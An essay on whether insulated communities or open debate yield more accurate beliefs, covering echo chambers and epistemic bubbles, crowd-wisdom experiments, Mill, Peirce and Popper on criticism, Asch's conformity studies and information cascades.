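# Insulated communities and open debate: which produces more accurate beliefs and moral judgements

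## What counts as an insulated community, a contested debate and an accurate belief

People get most of their beliefs from other people, and groups differ in how much disagreement they allow. Members of an insulated community hear few outside challenges to their shared views, or dismiss the challenges they hear. A close-knit sect, a party's online forum or a research school that reads only its own journals can work this way. In contested debate, people who disagree can criticise each other's claims and must answer criticism, as they do in a courtroom or a good seminar. Philosophers have long argued over which arrangement leaves people with truer beliefs and better moral judgements. Psychologists, political scientists and modellers of social networks have since tested parts of the answer. Their results conflict, partly because researchers use words like "echo chamber" and "accurate" to mean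 different things.

*Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (George Washington University, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers asked groups made up only of Republicans or only of Democrats how much unemployment changed while Barack Obama was president of the United States. The question has a known answer, since the official rate fell by about three percentage points. If five members of one party discussed it at one table and five people from both parties discussed it at another, most people would call the first table insulated and the second contested. But they would be guessing what happens at each table, and they could be wrong.

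### Membership, challenge and trust

Membership is the easiest feature to observe. The one-party table is a like-minded group because its members start on the same side of the question, whether or not they exclude anyone.

Whether people challenge each other's claims is separate from whether they share the same politics. One of the five party members may be an economist who asks everyone for a source and rejects weak ones. The people at the mixed table may be colleagues who don't want to quarrel over politics, so each states a number and nobody objects.

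People at either table can also differ in how much they trust outsiders. If both tables are given official unemployment figures, someone who believes the statistics office will correct a bad guess on the spot, and someone who thinks the office invents its numbers will not.

Studies tend to vary one of these properties and then draw conclusions about insulation in general. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had 391 groups of three people discuss one of three contested US policies by text chat. They compared groups by membership, setting "one-sided" groups against "two-sided" groups that had at least one supporter and one opponent. Chance alone did not determine which groups were one-sided. Recruits leaned heavily one way on some topics, so 52.8% of the groups on public broadcasting were one-sided, against 16.8% of those on police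 facial recognition and none on work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. A raw comparison of the two kinds of group is therefore partly a comparison of topics. The properties are even harder to separate outside the laboratory. Tokita, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Collective wisdom in polarized groups*, attribute the lack of a general theory of partisan crowds to this difficulty, because groups that hold opposing views usually also have little contact with each other.

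### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* drew the distinction between the two that most later writers use. An epistemic bubble is a network that omits relevant voices, which can happen without anyone intending it. People choose friends they like, who tend to be similar to them, and then rely on those friends for news. Nguyen imagines a social circle made up entirely of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. Someone who relied on them for news could hear all about new opera and miss that the country was sliding into fascism, because of gaps in the network's coverage rather than any member's failings.

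Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community that creates a large gap in trust between members and non-members. It does this by attributing faults such as dishonesty or malice to outsiders and treating insiders as more credible. Membership also requires agreement with a set of core beliefs, which include the reasons for distrusting outsiders. Nguyen adapts the idea from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, who studied the audience of the American talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh. Five party members who have never come across the unemployment figures are in a bubble, while five who know the figures but regard them as fabricated may be in an echo chamber. Exposure to outside evidence can burst a bubble but, Nguyen argues, may strengthen an echo chamber.

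Either structure can exist without the other. Bouwknegt, in *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs*, illustrates this with a simulation by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall in which every agent hears every other agent, so no bubble can form. But the agents discount evidence from anyone whose belief is far from their own, and the population often splits, with one camp ending up certain of a falsehood and unmoved by the other camp's results.

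Much of the evidence on "echo chambers" concerns bubbles. Nguyen gives the example of James Nelson and James Webster, who argued that echo chambers don't exist because American liberals and conservatives visit the same media sites for similar lengths of time. Those data are evidence against bubbles but not against echo chambers, since a reader can spend an hour on a site and believe none of it. Bouwknegt finds the same confusion in studies that reach the opposite conclusion. One such study reported echo chambers among Twitter users arguing over vaccines because the two camps rarely interacted. This confusion explains part of the dispute over how common echo chambers are. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, found that results vary with the definition and the measure, such as whether researchers record who is connected to whom or what people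 see.

Judging whether a group's members are right requires comparing their beliefs with the facts, because the group's structure alone does not show whether those beliefs are true. Nguyen grants that an anti-Nazi in Germany during the Nazis' rise would have done well to deeply distrust the people around them.

### Accuracy, and what studies measure in its place

Accuracy is how close a belief is to the truth. A numerical estimate is judged by its distance from the true value, and an answer to a yes-or-no question by whether it is right. Many studies of group discussion measure something other than accuracy.

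Confidence is the most tempting substitute for accuracy. People grow more confident when they learn that a majority shares their view, according to a 2007 result reviewed in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026). Often they are right to, because independent agreement is evidence. But in Nguyen's example, someone who believes in the Paleo diet gathers a circle of trusted peers because they believe in it too. Choosing them this way guaranteed that they would agree, so their agreement should add almost nothing to anyone's confidence. Nguyen, borrowing from Wittgenstein, compares the mistake to reading the same headline in many copies of one newspaper and feeling surer each time.

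Extremity is also distinct from accuracy. Like-minded groups tend to become more extreme in their original direction after discussion, which psychologists call group polarization. Researchers can detect this shift only by asking people for their position before and after they talk, as Li and colleagues did. The researchers also scored the quality of the conversation and asked people how certain they felt. None of these measures shows accuracy, because whether to fund public broadcasting has no correct answer to check against. Where a correct answer exists, it is sometimes the extreme position. A group of doctors who began by suspecting that smoking causes lung cancer and ended up sure of it would have become both more extreme and more accurate.

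Agreement between camps can mislead in the same way. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* reports an experiment in which people were paid for correctly judging whether unfamiliar political claims were true. Most of the partisan difference survived the payment. The researchers defined partisan bias as the gap between how an average conservative and an average liberal classify a message, and they point out that relabelling the true messages as false leaves this number unchanged. The gap is a sound measure of disagreement, but two parties could reduce it to zero by agreeing on a falsehood.

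Accuracy is harder to establish for moral judgements because there are no official statistics to check them against. Nguyen suggests that morality may be a "cognitive island", a domain with no empirical test of whether a supposed expert really is one. Anyone who calls a moral judgement accurate must first defend a standard of accuracy, and people dispute those standards too.

### Members, averages and votes

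Even when the truth is a known number, "the group became more accurate" can mean that the members' own beliefs moved closer to the truth, that the average of their beliefs did, or that more of them now vote for the right answer. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) distinguishes the first two: "the error of the average is not equivalent to the average error."

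Invented guesses for the two tables show the difference. The true change is −3 points, and a guess's error is its squared distance from that value, as is usual in this research.

| | One-party table | Mixed table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses (percentage points) | −2, +1, +1, +2, +3 | −7, −5, −2, +1, +3 |
| Group average | +1 | −2 |
| Error of the typical member | 18.8 | 14.6 |
| Error of the group average | 16 | 1 |
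| Variance of the guesses | 2.8 | 13.6 |
| Members who say, correctly, that unemployment fell | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

In each column, the error of the typical member equals the error of the average plus the variance. This holds for any set of guesses:

average individual error = error of the group average + variance

The variance is the part of the error that comes from members missing the truth in different directions. Averaging removes it but leaves the bias that all members share. The people at the mixed table are individually not much more accurate than the party members, but they err in opposite directions, so their average is nearly right.

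Suppose the people at each table talk until everyone holds the table's average. At the one-party table, every member then says +1. The typical member's error falls from 18.8 to 16, and the group average stays the same. The vote gets worse, because the one person who knew that unemployment fell has joined the others, and all five are now wrong. A researcher could truthfully report that the conversation improved accuracy, left it unchanged or reduced it, depending on the measure. At the mixed table, the same process reduces the typical member's error from 14.6 to 1, and all five vote correctly.

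Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, apply the identity to changes over time. The change in individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance. Conversation usually makes people's opinions more alike, which reduces the variance, so members can become more accurate even while the group average drifts away from the truth. They become less accurate only if group error grows by more than the variance shrinks. Pilgrim and Becker checked this against 2,236 trials from six earlier papers, and opinions became more similar in 90% of them. Members who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in most of the conditions where the group average had worsened. The exception was a network in which a few central people had outsized influence, where members were no more likely to improve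 than to get worse when the average worsened. All the tasks were numerical estimates with a correct answer, so the result is not evidence that members would improve on other kinds of questions.

Votes behave differently from numerical estimates because nobody can vote for the average. In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) gave groups of 20 people factual questions with two possible answers, let them see how the others had answered, and asked again. Subjects were paid for correct answers. Groups that began with a correct majority gained 9.3 percentage points of accuracy on average, and groups that began with a wrong majority lost 6.3. People in the minority have more reason to switch than people in the majority, so the majority grows whether it is right or wrong. In one trial, a wrong majority of 53%, which one or two different answers would have overturned,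 grew to 74%.

A wrong majority can grow even when people give numerical estimates before they vote. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues reanalysed, people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. Their average estimate was 435 at first, and 74% would have wrongly said yes if asked whether the meal had fewer than 600. After they saw one another's estimates, the average rose to 466, closer to the truth, but the share who would have answered wrongly rose to 84%. In Becker and colleagues' model of repeated averaging, the majority shrinks only if the cut-off lies between the group's starting median and the value on which its members converge. Only 21% of the estimates in the reanalysed data fell in that range. These experiments mostly let people see only each other's answers. A minority with a convincing argument might do better, though Becker and colleagues expect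 that to be the exception.

### The rival answers

The case for contested debate is that criticism exposes errors that agreement hides. Nguyen describes a healthy community as one whose members regularly encounter contrary evidence and counterarguments, which limits how much credibility any one person can gain. Bubbles make errors harder to discover, and echo chambers remove that limit. The argument assumes that people change their minds when given good reasons. If they mostly defer to the majority, as the voters above did, open discussion will spread whatever the majority already believed.

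The experiment with the unemployment question supports defenders of like-minded groups. Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola grouped Republicans with Republicans and Democrats with Democrats, and let each person revise their answer after seeing those of others in the group. Individual beliefs became 35% more accurate, and the two parties moved closer together without communicating with each other. Becker cautions that participants had a motive to be accurate, which people stirring up a controversy may lack. In the simulations in *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024), even agents that aimed only for accuracy polarized, and communication sometimes helped them and sometimes did harm.

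Others think the best arrangement combines insulation and open debate, with small groups working separately before they pool their results. The science magazine Cosmos, in *Crowds within crowds are wiser still*, reported an experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues in which people gave individual estimates, discussed the questions in groups of five and agreed on group answers. The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 individual estimates. Discussion brought people within each group closer together but moved the groups further apart, which preserved the variety that averaging needs. The groups were separate only while they talked, and their members had no reason to distrust the other groups. The experiment therefore supports separating groups temporarily and then pooling their answers, but not permanently excluding critics.

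## Mill, Peirce and Popper on why beliefs need challengers

The philosophical case against permanently shutting out critics is much older than these experiments. Its best-known version is in the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill opposed government censorship, but he thought social pressure to hide unpopular opinions did more damage in the England of his day. Peirce and Popper later connected the need for challengers with the way science settles questions. All three relied on assumptions about how people behave when they argue, and those assumptions may be wrong.

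### Mill's argument in steps

Mill answers objections as he goes, and Finocchiaro (2005), in *Mill’s On Liberty and Argumentation Theory*, counted ten of them. Without the objections, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An opinion that someone wants to silence is true, partly true or false.
2. If it is true, silencing it stops people from exchanging their error for the truth.
3. If it is partly true, silencing it removes a part of the truth that the accepted opinion lacks.
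4. If it is false, silencing it leaves people with a true opinion whose reasons they don't understand, and in time they lose hold of its meaning as well.
5. So silencing an opinion does harm in every case.
6. The people who silence it cannot be sure which case they are in, because they have prevented the discussion that would help them find out.
7. The harm always outweighs any good that silencing does, so nobody should silence an opinion.

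The weakest part of Mill's argument is the claim that the harm of suppressing an opinion always outweighs the good. Lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Liberalism, Toleration, and Freedom of Speech* (2023) raise the question of whether "suppressing it is bad either way" is strong enough for Mill's purposes. It isn't, since an action can do some harm and still be worth taking. An official who suppresses a false rumour during an epidemic could agree that people will understand the truth a little less well as a result, and still think the suppression justified.

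Mill thought opinions were most often partly true. Educated people in the eighteenth century admired civilisation and modern science, while Jean-Jacques Rousseau attacked both and praised the simple life. Mill thought Rousseau was, on the whole, further from the truth than they were, but supplied truths they had left out. So a critic can be less accurate than the people he criticises and still make them more accurate. Similarly, at the mixed table in the unemployment example, people who erred in opposite directions produced a good average. Mill, however, expected people to combine their partial truths by arguing. He thought few minds could do this fairly, so it usually took a rough struggle between opposing sides.

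### The assumption of infallibility

Mill called all silencing of discussion "an assumption of infallibility". He objected to people deciding a question for others without letting them hear the opposite case, not to their feeling certain.

Mill's opponents reasonably replied that governments already levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they should also be free to act against a doctrine they honestly believe to be dangerous. Mill answered that people may presume an opinion true if everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has. Presuming it true in order to prevent refutation removes the reason for trusting it. A government can learn from complaints that a tax is bad, but a censor silences the people who would complain.

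Some defenders of censorship said they were protecting a belief because it was useful to society, whether or not it was true. Mill replied that a belief's usefulness is also a matter of opinion, which people need discussion to judge. His favourite cautionary example was the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the wisest and gentlest ruler of the ancient world. Marcus Aurelius persecuted Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would dissolve society.

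### Knowing only one side

Mill also argued that a believer who cannot answer the other side "has no ground for preferring either opinion". He made an exception for geometry, where all the argument is on one side. On other subjects, he thought, reasons support a belief only if they are better than the reasons for its rivals.

Chemistry, which Mill mentions in passing, has a clear example. When a candle under a glass jar goes out, a pupil who has learned the modern theory takes this as proof that burning uses up oxygen. But chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, could also explain it by saying that the air in the jar had absorbed all the phlogiston it could hold. The pupil's evidence fits both theories. Metals gain weight when they burn, which favours oxygen, but a pupil who has never heard of phlogiston has no reason to care about that fact.

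Mill added that people should hear the opposing arguments from someone who believes them, because a teacher who rejects a view tends to present a weak version of it.

Mill's test is very demanding. One question in the MIT OpenCourseWare slides is whether most people know, by this test, that the Earth is roughly round. Few could defend that belief against a well-prepared opponent. Mill considered whether a small number of experts could keep the argument going while everyone else trusted them. He replied that experts can answer only the objections that someone is free to raise, and that the public can trust the answers only if the objectors may say that they are unsatisfied. He also thought it impossible in practice to let the educated read a book and keep it from everyone else.

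These are good reasons for letting somebody object somewhere, but they don't show that every believer must hear the objections in person. Someone who trusts astronomers because anyone may challenge them has a reason to believe that the Earth is round, even if he loses an argument about it. Mill's demand makes more sense as a standard for a community than for each of its members.

### Dead dogma

Mill thought that silencing even a wholly false opinion would turn the accepted one into "a dead dogma, not a living truth". The first converts to a creed, he wrote, typically have to fight for it, so they know what they believe and why. Once the creed has won or stopped spreading, people inherit it from their parents. They hear no objections and forget the answers, and eventually they repeat phrases that have little effect on their conduct. He reckoned that not one Christian in a thousand judged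 his behaviour by the New Testament rather than by the customs of his nation or class.

Mill's "dead dogma" argument mostly concerns understanding, because someone who holds a true belief without knowing the reasons for it is still accurate. It bears on accuracy only over time. Mill warned that beliefs without grounds give way to "the slightest semblance of an argument" once critics get in, so a sheltered community could lose a truth quickly.

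Mill's evidence was a sketch of religious history. He observed that doctrines peculiar to one sect stay livelier than doctrines all sects share, and he thought this was partly because the sect has to defend them more often. He welcomed growing agreement on true opinions, but hoped that teachers would find substitutes for real opponents, as Socrates had done with his questioning.

### Why insulated belief breaks down

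Mill noticed that people who trust "the world" usually mean their own party, church or class, and that the causes that made a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist in Peking. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American philosopher and logician Charles Peirce asked what happens when believers notice this for themselves. He started from the idea that doubt is uncomfortable and belief is calm. On his account, inquiry is the struggle to get from doubt to belief, and it ends as soon as a belief is firm, whether or not it is true. He then compared ways of making beliefs firm.

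The simplest method of settling belief that Peirce describes is tenacity, in which a person picks an answer, repeats it and avoids anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce thought it pointless to call such a person irrational, since he isn't trying to be rational. But the method fails in practice because people live among others. Sooner or later the believer meets people who think differently, and it occurs to him that their opinions may be as good as his own.

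Under the method of authority, an institution fixes belief for everybody. It teaches approved doctrines, keeps people ignorant of others and punishes dissenters. Peirce thought this far more successful than individuals clinging to their own beliefs, noting that some organised faiths had lasted for very long periods. The method's weakness is that no institution can regulate every opinion. A few people look at other countries and other ages, see that they hold their beliefs only because of an accident of upbringing, and begin to doubt.

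Peirce's argument is about whether insulation lasts, and even there it is limited, because he expected authority always to govern most of mankind. It also depends on people taking a stranger's opinion to be as good as their own. Members of an echo chamber, in Nguyen's sense, have learned to think outsiders' opinions are worse, so meeting critics need not shake their beliefs. Peirce himself describes authority as protected in this way, with the institution teaching people to regard unusual opinions with hatred and horror.

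Peirce argues more briefly that insulated beliefs are likely to be false as well as unstable. If whim or upbringing fixes a belief, there is no reason to expect it to agree with the facts.

Peirce did not think free conversation was enough to put this right. People can talk openly and settle on whatever seems "agreeable to reason", as he thought metaphysicians had always done. Plato found it reasonable that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony, while Kepler once preferred a scheme based on geometrical solids. Talking could not settle which was right, and Peirce compared changes of opinion in metaphysics to changes in fashion. The method of science settles questions by something "upon which our thinking has no effect", and critics need something of this kind to point to. If moral questions have nothing like it, as Nguyen suspects,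 then Peirce's objection to metaphysics applies to moral debate as well.

### What criticism must be able to do

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, the Austrian-born philosopher of science Karl Popper (1962) made criticism the centre of a theory of knowledge. He thought philosophers had wasted their time looking for the most reliable source of knowledge, because every source can mislead. He asked instead how people can detect and remove errors. His answer was that they make guesses, try hard to refute them, and provisionally keep those that survive. People need not be good at criticising their own guesses, since others will do it for them.

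Removing bad theories works only if people propose enough theories, the theories differ enough from each other, and the tests are severe. If every theory proposed is bad, criticism can at best identify the least bad one.

Criticism works, according to Popper, by pointing out a contradiction. The contradiction may lie inside a theory, or between the theory and another that people have reason to accept, or between the theory and the facts. The people who hear the criticism must then refuse to put up with the contradiction. Popper had a logical reason for insisting on this. Suppose someone accepts both "the sun is shining" and "the sun is not shining". The argument then goes as follows:

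- The sun is shining, so "the sun is shining or Caesar was a traitor" is true, because an "or" sentence needs only one true part.
- The sun is not shining, so the true part must be the other one. Caesar was a traitor.

The same steps prove that Caesar was not a traitor. A theory that contains a contradiction implies every statement, so it gives no information. A group that accepts contradictions can therefore listen to its critics without learning anything from them.

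A theory must also rule something out, or no fact can contradict it. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalled the theories that students in Vienna were discussing in 1919. Einstein's theory predicted that stars close to the Sun would appear slightly out of place, and astronomers could check this during an eclipse. If they had found no shift, his theory would have failed. The psychologist Alfred Adler traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. His theory could explain why one man drowns a child, because he needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and equally why another dies trying to save one, because he needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue.

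Popper also noticed that Marxists put disbelief in their theory down to class interest, and followers of Freud put it down to repression. Every objection then became one more confirmation. More objections would not help such a group, since its theory already explains why people object.

Popper thought discussion between opponents was more fruitful the more their backgrounds differed, as long as each was ready to learn from the other. He didn't think they had to share basic assumptions. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn disagreed with him about how much dogma scientists need.

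### Critics, judges and people who change their minds

Open debate will work as these philosophers hoped only if there are critics, listeners can tell better arguments from worse ones, and people revise their beliefs accordingly. These conditions affect how strongly a belief's survival in debate supports its truth. If a belief starts with an even chance of being true, the chance that it is true after surviving is the survival rate of true beliefs divided by the sum of the survival rates of true and false beliefs.

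| | True beliefs that survive | False beliefs that survive | Chance that a survivor is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No critics | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Critics, and hearers who judge well | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Critics, and hearers who cannot judge | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Critics, and hearers who prefer the falsehood | 40% | 80% | 33% |

Popper would have rejected the calculation, because he denied that passing tests makes a theory probable, but it captures Mill's point about infallibility. If a belief has no critics, its survival is no evidence for it, and we can know this without an experiment. Whether surviving open debate is evidence for a belief depends on the people listening, which is an empirical question.

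Mill thought that persecution and social penalties could silence critics. He called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution, and wrote that the Reformation had broken out and failed at least twenty times before Luther. He thought truth's one advantage was that people would keep rediscovering it until it appeared at a favourable time. The slides from MIT OpenCourseWare include the objection that people can keep rediscovering a falsehood too. Peirce's external check suggests a partial answer, since the facts stay the same and keep prompting people towards the truth. But hopes and fears also persist, which may explain why people still believe in astrology.

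The most doubtful assumption is that hearers can judge arguments. Mill wrote that on any matter not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge. He attributed mankind's general good sense to people's ability to correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. But if so few can judge, the rest must be following someone, and the outcome of discussion depends on whom they follow.

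Later writers often made the case for open discussion by comparing it to a market. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes did so in 1919, when he argued that an idea's success in open competition is the best test of its truth. In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox rejected the claim that people will hold more true beliefs if market forces alone regulate speech.

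They argue in part that its defenders misunderstand what competitive markets maximise. In standard economic theory, a perfectly competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off, by that person's own preferences, without making another worse off. It does not maximise the supply of any particular product. If readers prefer flattering stories to accurate ones, a market that works perfectly will supply flattering stories.

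Someone who buys shoes soon finds out whether they fit, but Goldman and Cox point out that people who receive a message may still be unable to tell whether it is true. Economists have shown that sellers will sometimes reveal the truth about their goods because buyers assume the worst when sellers say nothing. That result requires that buyers can verify what sellers tell them and that someone punishes liars, and few public debates meet those conditions. Even commerce doesn't rely on competition alone to expose lies. *The Worst Test of Truth* points out that American law on fraud and securities rests on the assumption that markets are particularly bad at identifying the truth.

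In *Facts and the First Amendment*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer lists demonstrably false claims that spread anyway, such as the story that Barack Obama was not born in America. Some defenders of free speech accept that such claims persist. A writer for FIRE, an American free-speech group, grants that the flat-Earth theory seems immortal, and defends free speech mainly as a way to learn what other people really think. Learning this makes people's beliefs more accurate, but only their beliefs about other people's opinions.

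None of this shows that insulated communities do better, because a falsehood that survives in the open might survive more easily where nobody is allowed to question it. A free market in speech is not the same as contested debate, in which people must answer their critics. A newspaper can ignore a correction forever, while a lawyer who ignores the other side's evidence will probably lose. Courts also restrict speech to improve accuracy. For example, American judges may exclude relevant evidence that would mislead a jury.

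Mill conceded that the freest discussion often makes partisans worse, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. He expected the benefit to go to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander". His argument therefore depends on an audience that hasn't already taken sides. Even scientists can be slow to correct themselves. Goldman and Cox cite research which found that printed corrections in physics journals did little to stop a published mistake from spreading. People also revise their beliefs for bad reasons, like the voters who moved towards the majority in experiments by Becker and colleagues.

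### Mill's conditions

Mill's case for free discussion rests on what it does for people. Turner (2021) therefore argues in *Introduction*, an essay that opens a set of journal articles on Mill, that evidence that free discussion stops people from learning from each other would matter to Mill. Mill accepted limits on discussion in moments of panic, and even a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency if it was committed to restoring freedom. Turner thinks that in ordinary times Mill would still probably conclude that restrictions make things worse, but he would have to look at the evidence first.

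Mill also thought that people who argue should state an opponent's view honestly, without exaggerating anything to discredit it or hiding anything that favours it. They should not infer bad character from the side a person takes. He thought the worst offence was to brand opponents as bad and immoral, as echo chambers do. Minorities suffer most from this, because abuse from the majority frightens people out of stating an unpopular view and stops others from listening.

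Turner takes these rules to mean that Mill was defending only frank and fair-minded discussion of public questions, not all speech. This reading makes Mill's claims more plausible, but his argument then applies less to the debates people really have. If only fair-minded discussion counts, a quarrel that leaves people more wrong than before can't count against him.

Mill did not want the law to enforce good conduct in debate. He wrote that people misrepresent each other in good faith all the time, and a court could rarely prove that someone had done it deliberately. He left enforcement to public opinion, which he also blamed for keeping heretics quiet. He was happy to think that many people who argued in public already largely met this standard, but he gave no evidence of how many did.

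## How conformity keeps weak ideas alive

Since Mill's time, psychologists have measured how strongly a group's agreement affects what its members say, and economists have worked out how a mistaken belief can spread among people who all reason well. A weak idea can survive without many convinced supporters. Some members repeat it because they fear disapproval, and others because they assume that so many people must be right. Both kinds of member make the agreement look stronger to the next person. Several members may also have the same objection without any of them saying so.

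### Asch's line experiments

Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes the best-known experiments on conformity, which means changing what one says or believes to match the group. Groups of seven to nine male students took turns saying which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one were following the experimenter's instructions. On 12 of the 18 trials they unanimously chose a line that was wrong by at least three quarters of an inch, and the one real subject, near the end of the row, had to answer in front of them. People who compare such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 subjects agreed with the wrong majority on 36.8% of those 12 trials.

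Most answers were therefore independent. About a quarter of the subjects never gave in, and Harford (2015), in *The truth about our norm core*, points out that only six of the 123 gave in all 12 times. He notes that psychology textbooks have mostly reported the conformity and left out the resistance.

Later experiments found somewhat less conformity. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments from 17 countries that used the line task. The average error rate was 29%, with individual results ranging from 0% to 60%. The strictest replications averaged 25%; *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) counts 44 of them. Bond and Smith also found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and was higher in countries where people put the group's goals ahead of their own. In the American studies, subjects conformed less when the majority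 was from outside their own group. Members of an insulated community mostly hear from their own side, so they may face stronger pressure to conform.

Franzen and Mader recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and seated each of them with five accomplices. When the accomplices all chose the wrong line, subjects did the same 33% of the time. Other subjects earned a Swiss franc for every correct answer, which reduced conformity by about a quarter, to 25%.

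The same subjects answered five political questions, which have no correct answer. When the accomplices said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the accomplices said the opposite. Across the five questions the gap averaged 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader call a conformity rate of 38%. Nobody answered the questions alone, however, so the figure measures the combined pull of two opposite majorities, not how far either one moved people from their own opinions. The questions were also mild and the accomplices were strangers, so people might behave differently among friends or on a subject they care about.

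### Fear of disapproval and trust in other people's judgement

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two reasons people go along with a group. Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, for example to avoid ridicule. Informational influence leads people to accept what others say as evidence about the facts. People who give in to normative influence may still privately disagree and could speak up later, but those who give in to informational influence have changed their minds, so the group loses them as objectors.

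Both appear in Asch's interviews with his subjects. Some had quickly concluded, "I am wrong, they are right." Others said they hadn't wanted to spoil the experimenter's results, and some thought that disagreeing revealed a defect they had to hide.

Deutsch and Gerard gave 101 students the line task. In some sessions the student sat with three accomplices, as in Asch's classroom. In others, partitions hid the students from one another, and each answered by pressing a button. Lights on a panel supposedly showed the others' choices. Each student faced a wrong majority on 24 trials.

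| Condition | Average errors out of 24 |
| --- | --- |
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Face to face, after writing down and signing an answer | 2.52 |
| Hidden | 5.92 |
| Hidden, after writing an answer on a pad and then erasing it | 3.90 |
| Hidden, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |

Hiding the students from one another reduced their errors only slightly. Some didn't realise that they were anonymous, but the students still made far more errors than people do alone. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that the students had conformed partly because they treated the other answers as information.

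Each member of the five groups that made the fewest errors would win a pair of theatre tickets. This gave the students a shared reason to be accurate, but making them a team more than doubled their mistakes compared with students who had no prize. Seven of the fifteen students competing for the tickets mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, while none of the students without a prize did.

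Rewarding individuals for accuracy has had mixed effects on conformity. Franzen and Mader review an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which a reward cut conformity by about half when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. Informational influence would produce this pattern, because a person who wants to be right and can't see clearly has more reason to rely on what others report.

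### What one ally does

Asch also varied the size of the majority. A single opponent had little effect, and subjects erred 3.6% of the time. Two opponents raised this to 13.6% and three to 31.8%. Adding more made little difference, and with fifteen opponents the error rate was 31.2%.

Breaking the majority's unanimity mattered much more. When one other person gave the correct answers, subjects made a quarter as many errors. Their errors also fell, to 9%, in a version where an accomplice disagreed with the majority by choosing a line even further from the correct length than theirs.

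When a partner who had disagreed with the majority joined it after six trials, subjects gave in about as often as if they had been alone from the start. When the partner instead left the room for an appointment, errors rose less. If real communities work the same way, a dissenter who publicly recants makes the remaining doubters more likely to give in than one who leaves.

These results suggest that a plainly false belief rarely lasts long just because people fear standing out. Suppose three members of a group doubt it and each keeps quiet 37% of the time, regardless of what the others do. All three will keep quiet only about 5% of the time, and once one speaks, the other two will find it easier to do so. Weak ideas probably last longer where the facts are hard to check, or where the doubters don't know about each other.

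### Information cascades

A wrong belief can spread even if nobody fears disapproval. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for someone to copy earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

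Suppose people in a queue must each choose between two remedies, X and Y, only one of which works. At the start, both are equally likely to work. Each person has a private hint, such as the result of a small trial at home, which is right two times in three.

1. The first person follows their own hint, so everyone can work out what it was.
2. The second person makes the same choice if their hint agrees. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out, and the second person tosses a coin.
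3. If the first two chose differently, the third person knows that their hints conflicted, and is in the same position as the first. If both chose X, the third person should choose X even with a hint that favours Y.

The first choice of X makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of X. The second choice is weaker evidence, because it may have come from a coin toss. After a first choice of X, the second person also chooses X five times in six if X works and four times in six if it doesn't, so the odds rise only to 5 to 2. A private hint for Y halves them to 5 to 4, which still favours X. The third person therefore chooses X whichever hint they get, and that choice gives the fourth person no new information. Everyone after that faces the same odds and does the same.

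The chance that the queue goes wrong follows from what the first two people do:

| First two people | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| Both choose the remedy that works | 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9 |
| Both choose the remedy that doesn't | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 |
| They choose differently, and the next two start afresh | 2/9 |

A cascade is wrong two times in seven, or about 29% of the time. The chance that none has begun after ten people is about 1 in 1,800. Someone who used only their own hint would be wrong 33% of the time, so a queue of a thousand people does little better than one person.

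The thousand people have more than enough evidence between them. If 101 of them announced their hints and everyone followed the majority, they would choose wrongly less than once in a thousand times. *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012), a post on the blog The Noisy Channel, makes the same comparison with 100 people who decide independently. The queue fails because people can see others' choices but not the evidence behind them.

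How people break ties also matters. If the second person trusted their own hint instead of tossing a coin, the queue would go wrong one time in five, the figure given in The Noisy Channel's *An Information Cascade* (2010). The second person would do no better, since the two remedies look equally good to them, but their choice would give the people behind them a reliable clue.

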